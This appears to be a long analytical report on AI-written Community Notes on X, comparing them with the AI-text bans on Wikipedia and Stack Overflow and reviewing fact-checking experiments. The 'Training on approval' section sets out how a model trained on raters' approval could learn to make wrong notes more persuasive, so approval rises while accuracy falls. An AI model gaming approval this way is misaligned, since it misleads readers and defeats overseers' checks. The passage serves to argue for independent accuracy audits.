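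Besides persuasive errors and overloaded raters, the proposal listed the risks that human writers might lose interest once machines were doing most of the work and that notes might converge on one bland style.

### From a user's request to a published note

Anyone can build an AI writer, but it has to pass a test before raters see its notes. According to Miller and colleagues, the test covers the writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% need working links, and an automated classifier has to find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. Another model scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinions, and at least 30% of the notes have to score higher than the lowest-scoring fifth of helpful notes. None of these checks measures accuracy directly. By mid-2026, 65 accounts had begun the process, 32 had published a note for raters, and 19 of those were still active.

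Users influence which posts the AI writers see. They can request a note, or ask Grok under a post whether it is true, which X treats as a weaker signal. X sorts the posts into four feeds, the smallest of which contains the posts with the most demand:

| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of a post | Share of posts with helpful human notes that the feed covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
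| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

The small feed is the easiest place to write a successful note, but many of its posts have already mostly finished spreading. Writers have to earn access to the larger feeds. To access the largest, a writer needs at least 100 more helpful notes than "not helpful" ones over the previous 90 days.

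X also runs its own AI writer, which it has released as open-source software. The program first predicts whether a post will get a helpful note from anyone, and skips those that seem unlikely to. Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts, one a general-purpose model and the other with extra training on Community Notes data. Each can draft up to three notes, or none.

Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike or that repeat a recent mistake. For posts with pictures or video, another check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources. For example, if a photograph is described as old in a draft, the linked page must show the same photograph.

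Once raters can see a note, the program checks its ratings every minute. It can delete the note after only three ratings if it seems very likely to fail. Deletion saves raters' time, but it might also make AI notes easier to suppress, because a few hostile early raters could be enough to remove one.

Of every 10,000 posts in the largest feed in June 2026, the program flagged about 1,700 as promising, drafted notes for 1,120 and submitted them for 130. Raters judged the notes on 14 of those posts helpful.

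The prediction at the start is based on whether past posts received a helpful note, so it can't easily distinguish a post that needs no correction from a false one on which raters always deadlock. For both, it predicts that writing a note would be wasted effort.

### The quota

X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − "not helpful" notes) / all notes counted

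The count normally covers the past 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer doesn't suffer for choosing posts that few people saw. Suppose that 100 notes count, of which 24 are helpful, 4 are "not helpful" and 72 are undecided. The hit rate is (24 − 4)/100, or 20%, which is enough for the maximum quota:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
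| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the quota by ten. New writers start with ten notes a day, and no writer can submit more than five times its recent daily average, which prevents sudden surges. If raters reject three of a writer's last five decided notes, its limit falls to five a day. If they reject eight of the last ten, the limit falls to two.

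The hit-rate standard for AI writers is demanding. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% "not helpful", and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

The quota protects raters, but it also discourages AI writers from attempting difficult corrections. A correct note that deadlocks after 60 ratings counts against its writer as much as a mediocre note that nobody liked. A writer with a hit rate of 18% can submit 380 notes a day. If it covers enough divisive posts to lower that rate to 17%, its daily limit falls by 60. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* documents an AI writer that covers only American politicians, federal policy and elections, and its builder expects a low helpfulness rating for that reason.

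X could reduce this problem by calculating the hit rate separately for each subject. A writer that corrected election rumours would then compete with others doing the same, not with one that identified fake celebrity photographs.

### What X's writer achieved

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, X's own writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while receiving only 22% of the ratings. It had almost four times as many helpful notes per rating as everyone else combined. Its notes received 55% of the views of helpful notes. On 60% of the posts where it competed with at least one other writer, it was first with a note that stayed up.

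These results ease the worry about overloading raters more than X's critics might have expected. The program rejected about five of every six drafts before anyone rated them, and it deleted weak notes before they collected dozens of ratings.

Ratings per helpful note is still an incomplete measure of efficiency, because ratings that help stop a false note count as wasted. People can also ignore notes, so the ratings an AI writer saves don't necessarily go to other notes. Someone who would have rated a correction about a football transfer may have no interest in one about tax policy.

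### Whether AI notes add to human ones

Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% after AI writers arrived. The figure compares the four weeks before 1 September 2025 with the four weeks before 20 September 2026, and counts notes by both people and AI. Because it is a before-and-after comparison, it doesn't show how many notes people would have written if X had never admitted AI.

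A rough calculation suggests that the number of helpful notes written by people fell by at least 16% in a year. If there were 100 helpful notes a day at the start, an 86% rise means 186 a year later. X's own AI writer produced 55% of the helpful notes in September 2026, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. That is about 102 of the 186, which leaves 84 for people and other AI writers combined.

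X's team interprets its data more favourably. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write an alternative. That may be true, but it could also be true where the AI note replaced one that a person was about to write. In those cases, the AI note saved someone some work but didn't add a correction that would otherwise have been missing. AI notes increase coverage only on posts that nobody would have corrected, and the 42% includes both kinds of post.

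People showed no sign of writing less in the first seven months. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, Purnell (2026) counted about 60,000 human notes in September 2025 and 69,000 in February 2026. The March total was 54,000, but the data ended on 23 March, and the daily rate had hardly changed. Purnell concluded that AI notes weren't displacing human writers.

That conclusion came early. AI accounts wrote only 12.7% of the notes in March, but X's writer alone wrote 41% in June. Miller and colleagues' figures allow a rough update. X's writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts during those four weeks in June. If those notes were 41% of the total, everyone else wrote around 58,000, or 2,060 a day. People had written about 2,000 a day in September 2025 and 2,480 in February 2026. Human writing had evidently not collapsed by June, though it was probably below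 its February level.

People seem to have kept writing while fewer of their notes reached the public. Competition for ratings could be part of the reason. A public comment submitted to Meta's Oversight Board (2025) found that the numbers of ratings and active contributors on X had both been roughly flat for the two years to October 2025. If the total number of ratings is still flat and X's AI writer receives 22% of them, other notes have lost about a fifth of their ratings. The decline may also continue an earlier trend. According to Indicator, the success rate of human notes was already falling before AI arrived, and so was the number of monthly authors for most of 2025.

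X could measure displacement by keeping AI writers away from a random 5% of eligible posts and counting how many of those posts get a helpful human note. The company already randomises part of the process. In June, its program could submit a second AI note on a random tenth of posts. Withholding AI notes would leave some false posts uncorrected for longer, but AI writes most of the visible notes, so it would be useful to know what those notes replace.

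### Why outside evaluations disagree

Outside researchers disagree about whether AI notes are better than human ones. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an early analysis, identified eight AI accounts and found that raters judged their notes helpful about as often as human notes. Some of the AI notes were badly wrong. One implied that Donald Trump was no longer president, and another called him a private citizen, but raters kept both from appearing. The false note about MSNBC's Boston footage also came from an AI writer, which later acknowledged the mistake.

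Purnell's results were much more favourable to AI. Of 31,464 AI notes, 18.0% reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of 392,451 human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged helpful.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Their AI writer published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. Of the AI notes, 13.1% were rated helpful, compared with 18.0% of the human notes.

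| Comparison | AI notes that became helpful | Human notes that became helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 (Purnell) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The human notes in Li and Bakker's sample succeeded twice as often as human notes in general. They addressed posts on which several users had requested a note, and those posts probably had more readers and clearer errors than the average post with a note. AI writers get nearly all their posts from such requests, so much of their advantage in Purnell's comparison may come from working on posts where any decent note has a good chance of succeeding.

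The human group in that comparison also includes notes arguing that a post was not misleading, which AI writers aren't allowed to submit. These made up about 18% of human notes. Excluding them would raise the human success rate to at most 10.8%, so they don't explain most of the gap. At least one "human" account is also automated. Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* traced the most active account to Web3 Antivirus, a company that automatically posts warnings about cryptocurrency scams.

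Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite bias. Their AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both AI and human notes, two thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. X's formula pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero, so a late note is less likely to appear even if it is just as good.

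To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. They also compared the ratings that the same person gave to an AI note and a human note on one post. The two ratings were the same in 71.0% of cases, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%. These results suggest that the AI writer has a real but small advantage.

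The advantage also varied with raters' politics. After adjustment for differences between raters and notes, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker present their results as evidence of broad acceptance across political views, which is fair in that no large group preferred the human notes. But a writer that appeals mainly to one side and the centre will gain less from bridging than one would expect from its average rating.

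The choice of sources may explain part of this pattern. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, while human writers cited it in 1.6% of theirs. The AI also cited the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes more often, and human writers were over four times as likely as the AI to cite posts on X. Raters who distrust established news outlets may find the AI's sources less convincing.

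Both studies found that AI writers sometimes add notes to posts that don't need them. In Purnell's data, raters who disliked an AI note said it wasn't needed 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Li and Bakker noticed that their AI writer often took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally. It was most successful on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated images, for which it lacked specialised detection tools.

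Early deletion makes later comparisons even harder. Suppose an AI writer submits 1,000 notes, 90 are rated helpful, and it deletes 360 of the others. Its success rate is 9% across all the notes it wrote but 14% across those that remain. DiResta reports that X's accounts have a success rate of about 9% when deleted notes are counted, similar to other leading AI writers and below some of the most prolific human writers.

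### Training on approval

A rating of "helpful" measures agreement, which is reasonable evidence of accuracy when the writer is trying to inform people. It is weaker evidence when the writer is a model trained to get high ratings.

Li and colleagues proposed a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model learns to predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft note. The system combines these predictions into the score the note would probably receive under bridging, then uses that score as the reward to train the writing model. This should discourage notes that please only one side. They also suggested rewarding new approaches to avoid bland writing.

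X has trained its specialised version of Grok in this general way, based on what people previously found helpful. It has also trained one of the models that reject drafts to predict whether a note will be rated helpful. The model that writes notes and the model that screens them are therefore both trained largely to select for raters' approval.

An invented example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, of which 90 are accurate, and raters approve 20% of the accurate drafts but only 10% of the wrong ones. They publish 18 accurate notes and one wrong one, so about 95% of published notes are accurate. Further training teaches the model to make its mistakes more convincing, so raters approve 20% of the wrong drafts too and publish two wrong notes alongside the 18 accurate ones. Accuracy falls to 90%, the same as if they had chosen notes at random. But the model's overall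 approval rate has risen from 19% to 20%, so anyone watching only that number would think the model had improved.

The evidence so far doesn't show that this has happened. X's writer also has some protection, since the screenshot check compares a note with its sources and doesn't just predict whether people will like it. But approval ratings alone could never reveal the problem, so someone has to check accuracy separately.

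### What is known about accuracy

The reassuring audit of vaccine notes covers notes from before X admitted AI writers. *CommunityFact (2026)*, a collection of claims for testing misinformation detectors, provides a more recent check. It used helpful notes to label claims, and reviewers who judged the facts independently agreed with the labels in 90.3% of cases. In the other 9.7%, some claims had changed in meaning when they were extracted from posts and others involved contested questions of law or history, so the notes weren't necessarily wrong. The figure applies to helpful notes in general, so it doesn't show whether AI notes are more or less accurate than human ones.

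*Fact-check? (2026)* examines 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Over a third of the notes displayed on posts Grok judged accurate only added context or corrected a detail, which can be reasonable even if the post is accurate.

Contributors wrote critical notes on 25.4% of the posts Grok judged inaccurate and 10.0% of those it judged accurate, a ratio of about 2.5. Among posts with such a note, X eventually displayed one on 27.5% of the inaccurate posts and 15.5% of the accurate ones, a ratio of about 1.8. By this measure, raters help keep out unjustified notes, but the choice of which posts to write notes on matters more. As AI takes over that choice, accuracy will depend more on the AI's judgment and less on the raters who decide which notes are displayed.

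Grok is an awkward choice for judging these notes because X's AI writer also runs on versions of Grok, and the two could make the same errors. If both wrongly label a post false, the note on it will look correct.

In Purnell's data, raters gave incorrectness as a reason in 31.9% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 31.6% of those on human notes. Li and Bakker also found no clear difference. Raters don't seem to notice more factual errors in AI notes, but the main concern is errors they don't notice, which these ratings can't measure.

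A better audit would take a random sample of published AI and human notes, remove any sign of who wrote them and have specialists check every claim. A sample of 1,000 notes of each kind would probably be enough to detect a difference between 97% and 94% accuracy, but with 200 of each, a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Community Notes publishes the necessary data, so the audit wouldn't need X's permission.

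### Who writes the notes

Authorship quickly became concentrated in a few AI accounts. In November 2025 an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle became the most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes since the start of September (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). Six months later, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes. The AI share, including notes that people had helped to revise, peaked at nearly 59% on 5 May 2026, according to the tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*.

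In 2024, the top 1% of human authors already wrote almost a third of helpful notes, and the top 7.5% wrote half. But those authors were separate people with their own interests and blind spots.

In May 2026, Indicator described the people behind the AI accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. But the paper X's engineers published that autumn showed that X itself ran the six dominant accounts, which wrote over 90% of all AI notes in September. DiResta points out that Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and that X has now regained much of that power.

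X still can't publish a note without raters' approval, and it has released its AI writer's code and prompts for anyone to inspect. Its power is mainly over what raters consider. X's program accounts for most of the AI effort, so a subject it skips gets much less of that effort. X also chooses how confident the program must be before it submits a note, and what its models learn in training, which nobody can fully determine from the prompts.

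Miller and colleagues stress that X's writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and has the same quota. DiResta replies that costs can still differ under the same rules. X's program produced about 240,000 drafts in June to get some 3,600 helpful notes, or roughly 66 drafts for each. If a draft cost an outsider 10 cents, matching that output would cost $24,000 a month, with no income to cover it. Posts on X are also among the most useful sources for notes, and outsiders have to pay to search them automatically.

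Only writers with a strong record can see ratings in real time and use the largest feed, where posts appear soonest. Both advantages help them write more successful notes. These rules keep poor writers from wasting raters' time, but they also make it hard for a good new writer to catch up.

An AI writer is also limited by what it can read. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X (2025)* points out that Community Notes already relied heavily on professional fact-checkers, news media and Wikipedia. AI writers seem to need them even more. DiResta, who built one to correct rumours about the 2026 midterm elections, found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Election officials also post explanations on Facebook or X, where people can read them but her program often can't. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the information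 somewhere it can read.

The blocks are understandable because automated visitors can overload a small county's website, but they mean an official correction may be public for hours before an AI writer can cite it. Election offices could help by publishing corrections on one simple page that allows automated access. For now, AI writers still depend on professionals. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) likewise saw them as a support, not a replacement.

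### Collaborative Notes

X has also tried having people write notes with an AI, Grok. It launched Collaborative Notes in February 2026, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. When a contributor with a good record requests a note, Grok writes a draft. Others rate it and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to produce a new version. A note's status becomes final after two weeks without changes.

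*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes up to early May, which covered 10,600 posts. Of these versions, 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. If the 1.8% counts each version separately, it somewhat understates the system's success, because a post can have several failed versions before a successful one. Even then, at most about 3.3% of the posts received a helpful collaborative note.

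People's suggestions seemed to improve the drafts. Final versions scored higher than first versions on average, and notes with more revisions improved more. Some of this improvement may not be real, because low-scoring drafts are more likely to be revised. If an adequate draft happens to get a few harsh raters, the next version will probably score better even if Grok changes nothing important.

About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% discussed whether the post needed a note. Nearly half contained nothing that could be independently checked. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 4% of those that objected to the use of AI.

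The biggest problem was a lack of raters. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, even counting everyone who rated any version, which is generally too few for a note to reach helpful status. The median number of raters was 12 for notes by AI writers and 23 for human notes. Those who took part were mostly experienced, with an average of 936 past ratings, compared with 252 among people who rated other notes. Suggesting an improvement takes more effort than pressing a button, so the feature may have demanded the most from people who were already the most active.

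On 76.5% of the posts with Collaborative Notes, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. Some of those posts may have been too obscure or too difficult for other writers, which would also help explain the low success rate.

Revision makes the shortage of raters worse, because each new version starts with no ratings. Of the people who rated the first version of a note, only 41% rated the second, and 22% rated the fifth. The paper suggests carrying some information from old ratings over to new versions, using people who rated both to estimate how the other raters' opinions would have changed. That would save a lot of work when Grok only fixes a link or shortens a sentence. It would be riskier when Grok changes the main claim, because the new version could be credited with approval from people who had never read it.

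## Why Wikipedia and Stack Overflow barred AI text

X allowed AI writers but limited how much they could write. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, which also had too few people to check contributions, mostly barred AI text.

### Stack Overflow's emergency rule

Stack Overflow banned AI answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. The volunteer moderators who were on the site that weekend imposed the ban after consulting the company. They called it temporary because they didn't think they had the right to make it permanent, but it was still in force in July 2026. Under Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the ban covers everything except users' profiles, even answers that people write themselves and then ask AI to reword.

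The moderators mainly complained that AI answers were often wrong but looked plausible. People who couldn't or wouldn't test the answers were posting thousands of them, and an expert often had to read an answer closely to find the mistake. Judging bad answers one at a time was too slow, so the moderators decided to act against users instead. They can penalise someone for posting AI answers even if the answers are otherwise acceptable.

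Part of this reasoning is out of date. The claim that ChatGPT is too rarely correct dates from the week it was released, and models have become far better at programming since. But this improvement is only a weak reason to lift the ban, because anyone who wants a model's answer can ask the model directly.

### How Wikipedia's rules became stricter

English Wikipedia took more than three years to reach a similar rule. Editors widely agreed that AI text was a problem, but comprehensive proposals contained too many details for them to agree on, and only narrow ones passed.

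In August 2025, Wikipedia editors let administrators delete some AI-written articles immediately, without the usual week of discussion. One editor said in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* that if people can generate bogus content quickly, editors need to be able to delete it just as quickly. To qualify for immediate deletion, an article must contain something that any reasonable human review would have removed. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* lists the signs: remarks addressed to the chatbot's user, implausible references to works that don't exist, and nonsensical citations.

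In November, Wikipedia told editors in a two-sentence guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), not to generate new articles from scratch with a language model. The guideline did not prohibit using one to rewrite existing articles.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors prohibited the use of large language models to generate or rewrite article content. The guideline makes two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules.

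404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* gives the vote on the guideline as 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told 404 Media that complaints about AI text were overwhelming editors. Earlier that month, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Lebleu said in Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent can work 24 hours a day and so do far more damage than a person.

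German Wikipedia had passed a broader ban in February, by 208 votes to 108. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), the ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and editors may not copy a model's suggested wording except to correct spelling and grammar. They can still use AI to translate if they check the whole translation. Some opponents argued that such a far-reaching rule should need a two-thirds majority. The ban got 65.8%, three votes short.

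### What checking costs

Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. AI makes it easy to contribute without that effort.

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, has measured some of the work that AI text creates. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that an AI detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles from its programmes, and that about half of the staff spent a month reviewing them. More than two thirds of the flagged articles contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant source that didn't support it. Such errors take far longer to catch than invented references, which a quick search often exposes.

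The two-thirds figure helps explain why editors would rather delete AI articles than repair them. Suppose checking an article takes two hours and a third of the articles pass. Editors then spend six hours checking for each article they keep. If an experienced editor could write a similar one in five hours, it makes sense to delete the AI articles unread. The figure doesn't show how much worse AI text is than human text, because it covers only flagged articles and beginners misread sources without AI too.

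If a better model raised the pass rate to four in five, editors would spend only two and a half hours of checking per usable article, and deleting every AI-written article would be wasteful. This part of the case for a ban therefore weakens as models improve, though editors can learn the new pass rate only by checking many articles. Volume would still be a problem, because someone who submits 50 articles in an evening gives other people 100 hours of work.

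English Wikipedia has since shifted more of this work onto people who want to keep the text. Its guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content says that editors can, in some circumstances, revert a whole series of someone's edits without reviewing them, once they have established that the person has a history of using AI. Anyone may restore the text, but they have to check it against its sources first and take responsibility for it. Some good edits will disappear because nobody has time to check and restore them.

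### The case for a softer rule

A ban also stops people who use AI carefully. The editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said they assess, verify and reword a model's suggestions before using them. The Wikimedia Foundation prefers to avoid blanket rules, partly because Wikipedia already relies on automation. The foundation's strategy for 2025–28, whose motto is "Humans First", presents AI as a tool for research, finding errors and fighting vandalism.

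The Foundation and the editors disagree less than this suggests, because the English ban applies to AI text and not to such tools. One editor asked GPT-5 to look for mistakes in each day's featured article and got 56 suggestions in a month. A person can check a suggested error much faster than a whole article, and if they reject a wrong suggestion, readers never see it. But when the Foundation began testing AI-written article summaries in June 2025, editors objected, and it halted the rollout that month.

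Some editors also object to AI text for a reason that more accurate models wouldn't resolve. Barkeep49, an influential editor who welcomed the March guideline, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write the encyclopedia.

### Proving that a machine wrote it

Opponents of the German ban argued that editors couldn't enforce it without a reliable way to detect AI text. Even a fairly accurate detector makes many false accusations when most writers are innocent. Researchers at Princeton estimated that AI had generated about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024. At that rate, AI would have written 50 of every 1,000 new articles. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 45 AI articles and 19 human ones, so about 30% of its accusations would be false.

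These error rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to establish. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have mostly tested detectors on generic writing tasks, which differ from editing Wikipedia. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a sensible compromise, in which staff use a detector to choose which text to check but don't treat its result as proof. Both bans are similarly cautious, as the English guideline requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions and the German one rules out blocks in cases of doubt.

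There is little evidence on how enforcement has gone. More than 200 volunteers have joined a project to clean up AI text on English Wikipedia, and since September 2026 the editing software has warned people who paste text containing traces of a chatbot. This shows that editors are working hard, but nobody can count the AI text they miss.

False accusations are equally hard to count. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years who says he was wrongly accused mentions reports that several people left German Wikipedia after unfair attacks. He also describes an enforcer who hid invisible text in a message to test whether an editor was pasting messages into a chatbot, but the test found nothing. This is one aggrieved person's account, but such cases are predictable when editors have to judge by style.

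A ban also gives people who use AI a reason to hide it, which makes their text harder for others to find and check.

### Moderators against the company

The difficulty of proving AI use caused a strike at Stack Overflow. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop suspending people just because their posts looked AI-written. It argued that detectors and moderators were wrong too often and were driving away genuine contributors. Many moderators thought this made the ban unenforceable, and they stopped work in June. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on what evidence moderators could use.

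In July, during the strike, the company announced OverflowAI, a set of AI products including a tool for answering questions from the site's existing posts. In 2024 it agreed to supply data to Google and OpenAI. Some users tried to delete their answers so that OpenAI couldn't train on them, and *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* reports that the site banned them for it. The rule against posting AI answers never changed, although an article quoted in that report accuses the company of abruptly reversing its AI policy.

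The company had a commercial reason to keep that rule, since AI developers can generate answers themselves and presumably pay for human-written ones. Volunteers did most of the work of keeping AI answers out of the archive, but the company received the money.

### Korean Wikipedia's experiment

Korean Wikipedia deliberately allowed AI text. It relies on translation to grow, and one editor estimated that it has roughly 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. In spring 2025 another editor, working with Wikimedia Korea, released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate articles and adapts their links, references and templates. Users must turn it on in their settings, and the software tags every edit they make with it.

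Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* that only 55 editors used WikiVault in about its first ten months. Nearly 80% of them had already made more than 1,000 edits. The 55 editors used the tool to add 27% of all new text and create 7,607 articles, an average of 138 each.

Even experienced editors didn't always check the results. One of the ten interviewees usually published translations straight away and planned to review them later. Another said the sources in English articles were often hard to obtain in Korea, so "ultimately, you have to trust it". Reviewers fell behind, and one interviewee reported 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. Editors formed a team to work through the backlog, and in February 2026 they introduced a daily limit for each user. The person who proposed the limit feared the community might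 otherwise ban AI completely.

In the week of their creation, WikiVault articles were 13.7 percentage points more likely than comparable new articles to have text removed. A week later, they were about two points less likely to receive any edit. Authors may have made the early removals while tidying up their own translations. The lower chance of later edits could mean that the articles were good or that nobody had read them carefully.

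Interviewees also noticed that some editors had begun to treat English Wikipedia's style and choices as correct. This could make it harder to catch errors by comparing editions. Croatian Wikipedia's account of Jasenovac stood out because other editions contradicted it. If most editions translate the same English article, they will agree even when that article is wrong.

### What fact-checkers would hand over

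Bozkurt and colleagues asked 29 professional fact-checkers, whose organisations work in 41 countries, about Community Notes and X's plan to let AI write notes. They were willing to let volunteers handle claims that are easy to check and fairly harmless, such as an old photograph presented as new. They thought AI could help draft notes, combine several people's contributions and find existing fact-checks. Many already used it at work to transcribe and summarise.

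They wanted professionals to remain responsible for claims that are contested, technical or potentially harmful, and people to supervise whatever AI wrote. One worried that social media companies develop their AI in one part of the world and use it everywhere, so it gets local context wrong.

Bozkurt and colleagues drew on these views to propose a system in which AI sorts the posts that users flag and sends each to volunteers or professionals. This gives AI more influence than the fact-checkers' insistence on human judgment might suggest, because if the AI classes a dangerous rumour as trivial, no professional will see the rumour unless a volunteer passes it on.

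Interviews with 29 fact-checkers can show which arguments they make, but not how common each view is. All the interviews were in English, and only people who already used generative AI at work could take part, so the sample probably leaves out some of the technology's strongest opponents. The interviews ended in September 2025, the month X began admitting AI writers, so the answers are mostly predictions, and they come from people whose jobs Community Notes might replace.

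### Why a note is easier to admit than an article

The projects differ in how much a checker has to read, and in what happens if nobody checks:

| Project | AI text | What a checker reads | If nobody checks | Limit on volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Barred, with exceptions | An article and its sources | Readers see the text | The ban itself |
| Stack Overflow | Barred | An answer, often with code | Readers see the text | The ban itself |
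| Korean Wikipedia | Allowed through a tagged tool | A translation, the original and ideally its sources | Readers see the text | Daily cap for each user |
| Community Notes | Allowed | A few sentences and a link | The note stays hidden | Quota tied to ratings |

An AI-written Wikipedia article stays public with its mistakes if editors ignore it, so volunteers who care about the encyclopedia feel obliged to deal with it, however little effort its author made. A tired Community Notes rater can ignore an AI-written note because it won't appear unless enough other people approve it.

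X's quota also penalizes an AI writer for bad notes by letting it submit fewer. Korean Wikipedia's cap is cruder, because it limits careful translators as much as careless ones. A quota based on results would be hard to copy there, because most edits are never judged. Editors could measure how much of each person's text survives, but text can survive because nobody has read it, so the people with the best records might be those who wrote about the most obscure subjects.

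## What controlled experiments show about checking claims with AI help

Nobody knows how many errors Wikipedia's editors or X's raters miss, because there is no full list of errors to compare with their decisions. In an experiment, researchers can start with claims that specialists have already checked and count how often people judge them correctly, with and without AI.

### How many laypeople match a fact-checker

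*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) measured how many untrained people it takes to match professional fact-checkers. (Jennifer Allen of MIT is not the Allen who led the JAMA audit of vaccine notes.) Facebook gave the researchers 207 articles chosen by its software, which favoured those that were spreading widely or seemed likely to mislead. The researchers paid 1,128 Americans to rate 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professionals researched every article in detail.

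A politically balanced group of eight laypeople agreed with fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, if the group could see which website had published the article. The group's average rating had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, where 1 would be a perfect match. The fact-checkers' correlation with one another was 0.62, and the difference could be due to chance. Without the website's name, it took 12 people to reach similar agreement. Pooling judgments cancels the errors that people don't share, as in Condorcet's theorem.

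The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the professional fact-checkers often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict on only 49% of articles, and they agreed less about politics than about other subjects. The comparison also favours the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them, so it is easier to match. By a rough calculation, a fourth fact-checker would have had a correlation of about 0.72 with that average, compared with 0.66 for groups of 22 laypeople.

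Groups of 26 laypeople correctly classified articles as true or not true 83% of the time when the three fact-checkers agreed with each other and 74% of the time when they disagreed. Despite these errors, such groups could help a platform decide which articles to send to professionals.

These raters also couldn't choose what to rate, which protects against coordinated groups in the same way as the ratings that X requests. But somebody has to pay or persuade people to judge articles they didn't pick.

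*Trust the crowd* reports that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced people's confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones. But this finding is about persuasion, and a wrong fact-check can also persuade people.

### Early experiments with AI advice

Matthew DeVerna, Harry Yaojun Yan, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer tested an early version of ChatGPT as a fact-checker in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false political headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones.

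When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. They also believed a false headline more when ChatGPT labeled it unsure, perhaps because they took "unsure" to mean "possibly true". Fact-checks written by humans did improve people's judgment of the headlines.

In the same year, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair tended to do better than the person alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

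A weaker judge will have a hard time improving on a stronger one. Suppose an AI is right about 90 claims in 100, and a person overrules it on ten of them. The pair beats the AI alone only if at least six of those ten were among the AI's ten mistakes, whereas overruling it at random would catch only one on average.

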